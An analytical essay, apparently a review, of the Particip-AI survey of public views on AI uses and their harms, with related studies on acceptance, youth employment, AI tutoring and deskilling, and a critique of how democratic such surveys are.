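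About 17 people named distrust of institutions as a misuse harm, and one feared that failures would lower trust in medical professionals. The worry is sensible, but incident databases would rarely record this harm because distrust builds up over many events and no single report captures it. The codebook that Jiao and colleagues used includes a code for erosion of trust in public information, but none of their 1,331 incidents received it.

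Participants rarely mentioned environmental harm, which appeared in only 1.4% of misuse answers and 1.7% of failure answers. It is also rare in the incident studies. It made up about 3% of the researchers' list and at most 0.3% of the developers' list. Here the experts raised a harm that participants and the news seldom mentioned.

Participants named many malicious uses and developers named few, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The survey required every participant to describe a malicious use, while model cards don't require this of developers. Developers might name many more if asked the same question.

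The Collective Intelligence Project's earlier *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) asked about risks more directly. In it, 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population, completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure when it came to "making AI safe for the public". They chose between two endings at a time and could add their own. OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results.

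Misuse, including misinformation, hate speech and help with violence, ranked highest among the specific kinds of risk. This matches the fears in *Particip-AI*, even though nobody here was required to name a misuse. The organisers shaped the choices by writing 92 of the 136 endings, but participants wrote all of the top five. The highest-ranked ending was that people should fully understand these systems and not over-rely on them.

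Oversight, public understanding and governance all ranked above every specific risk. *Particip-AI* gave participants little opportunity to express that preference, because its survey asked what could go wrong with a use but not who should be in charge of preventing it.

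## Whether a use should be developed, and what happened to work and learning

Participants in *Particip-AI* found it harder to say what people would lose without their chosen AI use than to name harms from its misuse or failure. When asked about its absence, 16.6% answered that it would do no harm, compared with 1.7% for misuse and 3.7% for failure. One person wrote that without the technology "we won't know what we are missing out on".

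The losses people did name were mostly of human potential (32.9%), meaning wasted time, inefficiency and stunted personal growth, or of information and access to resources (26.1%). People found gains slightly easier to name. If nobody developed the use, 26.4% expected people to depend less on technology, 20.7% expected them to learn more skills, 17.6% expected safer jobs, and 13.2% expected people to turn to one another more. About a tenth saw no gain.

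Some of these gains and losses concern the same thing. One participant worried that immigrants would lose easy help with translation, and also expected that without it "more people would strive to learn the local language", and both could well be true.

### The verdicts

In the end, 83% of participants said that somebody should develop their chosen use and 17%, about 51 people, said that nobody should. They rejected 28.1% of work uses, 21.4% of uses meant to help society and about 14% of personal uses. The work figure represents only nine of 32 people, so three fewer rejections would have brought it close to the average.

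Participants' verdicts didn't simply follow from their ratings. For work uses, they rated the harms of development above its benefits (5.75 against 4.94 on the eight-point scale) and the benefits of not developing them above the harms (4.11 against 3.64). Yet 72% of those who had chosen a work use wanted it built. This may be partly because the ratings left out likelihood, so a person could think misuse would be terrible but support development because they thought it unlikely.

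Two participants wrote about AI transport for disabled people and disagreed about whether it should be developed. Both thought that disabled people would lose something without it. The one who wanted it developed saw one advantage in not doing so, "no risk of malfunction during driving task". The other rejected it, with the highest confidence the form allowed, because "human workers would keep their jobs". Better engineering could remove the first person's worry but would make the second person's worse, since a reliable driverless bus replaces more drivers than a faulty one. The researchers saw a similar pattern in other answers, where people who rejected a use tended to value what humans would do in its place, while people who accepted it tended to think only of the faults that not developing it would avoid.

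### Did the questions about not developing reveal more?

The researchers used a linear mixed-effects model, a kind of regression, to estimate how strongly each rating was related to the verdict while holding the other four constant. They coded "should be developed" as 1 and "should not be developed" as −1, and converted all responses to a common scale.

| Rating | Coefficient (standard error) | p-value |
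|---|---|---|
| Harms of not developing | 0.27 (0.07) | below .001 |
| Benefits of not developing | −0.20 (0.06) | below .001 |
| Benefits of developing | 0.16 (0.07) | below .05 |
| Failure harms | −0.12 (0.07) | .08 |
| Misuse harms | −0.08 (0.07) | .30 |

A positive coefficient means that people who gave higher ratings were more likely to approve. The coefficients for the two harms of developing are not statistically significant at the usual threshold, a p-value below .05. The researchers concluded that asking about a world without the use gives "deeper insights into people's opinions about AI development" than asking only about a world with it.

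There is a good argument for asking about a use's absence, because the question makes people compare the use with whatever they would do otherwise. Someone might find an AI shopping assistant very useful but hardly miss it, and only how much they would miss it bears on whether it is worth building.

But the evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the gap between 0.27 and 0.16 could easily be chance. The gap is 0.11, and its standard error is about 0.10 if the two estimates are roughly independent. The evidence is better when the verdict is weighted by the participant's confidence, which raises the coefficient for the harms of not developing to 0.41, against 0.17 for the benefits of developing. But misuse and failure harms are also significant in the weighted version, so it would be wrong to conclude that participants ignored them.

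The order of the questions may also have mattered, because participants rated the world without their use immediately before giving the verdict, when those thoughts were freshest. The verdict question, as printed, also included an instruction to consider the good and bad of the use and the harm of going without it, but it omitted the benefits of going without it. The wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because those omitted benefits still had the second-largest coefficient.

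A bigger problem is that a person's general attitude to AI could explain both their ratings and their verdict. Of the people who rejected their own chosen use, 54.9% had said at the start that Tech-X should not exist, compared with 13.9% of all participants. Someone who dislikes AI in general will probably see little harm and plenty of benefit in a ban, and then vote for it. General attitude doesn't fully determine the verdict, though, since about 13 of the 41 people who opposed Tech-X still wanted somebody to build the use they had chosen.

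The researchers acknowledge that the answers generally reflected attitudes to AI, and that wording, format and order could have affected them. They also warn against reading much into differences between groups. Women approved less often than men, and people who knew more about AI approved more often, but participants were judging uses they had written themselves, so the groups may have been judging different things. Researchers could test the order effect fairly easily by asking a random half of participants about the world without the use first.

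### When everyone judges the same uses

*Why (Not) Use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) is the conference version of the follow-up, with 197 participants and ten fixed uses. One group of 100 judged five AI systems that would take over a job, and the other 97 participants judged five that would help with personal health.

The researchers again coded approval as 1 and rejection as −1, so an average of *m* means that a share of (1 + *m*)/2 approved. The average was 0.68 for personal health, meaning 84% approved, and 0.18 for replacing labour, meaning 59% approved. The table converts the average for each use the same way.

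| AI system | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition optimiser | 93% | 85% |
| Healthy food swaps | 90% | 79% |
| Health research summaries | 89% | 80% |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Lifestyle coach | 81% | 70% |
| Medical adviser | 67% | 62% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

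This is better evidence that people are wary of AI in jobs than the nine rejected work uses in the first survey. But the researchers described the job systems as taking over a human role and the health systems as serving the participant, so people may have been reacting to the replacement of workers rather than to the use of AI at work. Participants also had little objection to an AI that fixes computers. For most of the job systems, slightly more people would use the system than thought it should be developed, so disapproval may not stop people from using them.

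Participants also explained their verdicts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the explanations into two kinds of reasoning. Cost-benefit reasoning is based on results, such as wider access to medical advice, while rule-based reasoning is based on whether something is right or wrong in itself. Cost-benefit reasoning appeared in over 90% of answers about IT support and nutrition, and it was associated with approval. Rule-based reasoning was associated with rejection and was most common for the AI teacher (30%) and the AI lawyer (22%).

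The two can be hard to tell apart. Mun and colleagues give "Humans need human interactions in order to learn properly" as an example of a rule-based concern, but it is also a claim about how children learn, which a trial could test.

When people were asked what would change their minds about whether a use should be developed, only 7% of answers gave no applicable condition. For the health systems, people most often mentioned how well the system worked (53%). For the job systems, they mentioned effects on society (45%) slightly more often than performance (43%). One person would turn against the AI teacher if schools used it to replace teachers and save money. Developers would need to know these conditions, which a yes-or-no answer leaves out.

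*Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) was much broader, with 100 applications and 589 Americans who matched the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person rated 12 applications from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Replacing a worker because an AI does the job more efficiently averaged 3.68, a little below neutral, and replacing a human teacher with a robot lecturer averaged 3.72. Relying on AI for medical advice without a professional was rated lower, at 2.98.

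Participants also ticked which of five qualities each application had: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. Together these predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between applications, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. The 91.4% figure is partly inflated, because the same people judged both the qualities and acceptability, and might have ticked "dishonest" for anything they disliked. When Eriksson and colleagues balanced the views of people who accepted and people who rejected each application, the five qualities still predicted 46.6%.

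Particip-AI's ratings covered only benefits and harms. Participants could mention deceit or unaccountable officials in their written answers, but they had no separate way to say that a use was harmless yet wrong.

### Jobs

The fear that AI would take people's jobs has partly come true, though mainly for people at the start of their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed US payroll records up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses linked to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. In absolute terms, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations after November 2022 and grew by about 10% in the others.

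The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Participants wrote about workers keeping or losing jobs they already had, but the people most likely to have been harmed so far are those who never got a first job.

Whether AI caused the gap is still in dispute. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or account for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was in wide use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive patterns, not estimates of AI's effect. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version that reported a 16% decline, argue that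 its diagnosis is flawed.

Results from other countries differ. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. That resembles the American pattern. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Something other than AI therefore probably caused at least part of the decline.

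Announced layoffs are weak evidence of AI's effect on employment. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, says that employers sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they are making for other reasons, and that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. That effect may grow. In a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

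### Learning and dependence

Participants disagreed about whether AI would help or hinder learning, and trials of AI tutors have so far supported both sides. Three sets of results from 2026 stand out.

Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (June 2026) that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores there by 0.26 standard deviations. That gain would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile and is more than a typical year's progress in Sierra Leone. Stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and the rest. Because Google makes the tutor, an independent replication would be useful.

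In *One Click Away* (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, so the trial is better evidence of whether children will ask an AI for help than of what happens when they do.

The third study, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026), compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

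The trials differ in age group, country, product and measure of success, so averaging their results would mean little. A plausible reason the results split is that a teacher directed the work in Sierra Leone, while university students could choose when to use the AI instead of thinking for themselves. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems, but once they lost access they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers, instead of answers, largely avoided this harm.

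Participants worried about this dependence. When asked about misuse, 9.5% named overreliance, and 6.8% named it when asked about failure. In answer to the failure question, one person expected that people "will not learn to do anything on their own". Skilled adults may be at risk too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of examinations done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall.

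Both findings concern what people can do when they no longer have the AI. They don't show that people do worse overall while they still have it, and someone who always has a translator may reasonably decide not to learn the language. The participants who valued independence were judging how people should live as well as predicting what would happen, and no trial can settle that judgement.

### How democratic was it?

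The paper's full title calls Particip-AI "A Democratic Surveying Framework", but no developer had agreed to act on the answers. Any company could still have built the uses that the 295 people chose, even if all of them had rejected their own.

Critics have made this complaint about participatory AI in general. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) reviewed published projects and interviewed practitioners, and found that most projects consulted people without giving them power over decisions. Consultation can still improve a product, but the organisers decide what to ask, whom to ask and whether to listen, and they can present the exercise as public consent.

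*Particip-AI* describes its work more modestly, as "a first step towards democratic risk assessment and design", and publishes all the responses, so developers can at least read them. Calling it a first step is a fair defence, because ideas have to be collected before people can choose between them. But collecting ideas also meant that nearly every participant judged a different use, so there was no majority for or against any of them, and the survey couldn't have bound even a willing developer.

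The follow-up found majorities, including one against an AI elementary school teacher, but in groups of about 100 people whom the researchers recruited for variety rather than to represent the country. Mun and colleagues suggest that researchers next look for ways to connect lay people's views with developers' daily work, and study how group discussion changes those views. Neither step would require developers to act on them. The Collective Intelligence Project got slightly further in 2023, when OpenAI promised to respond, though not to comply.
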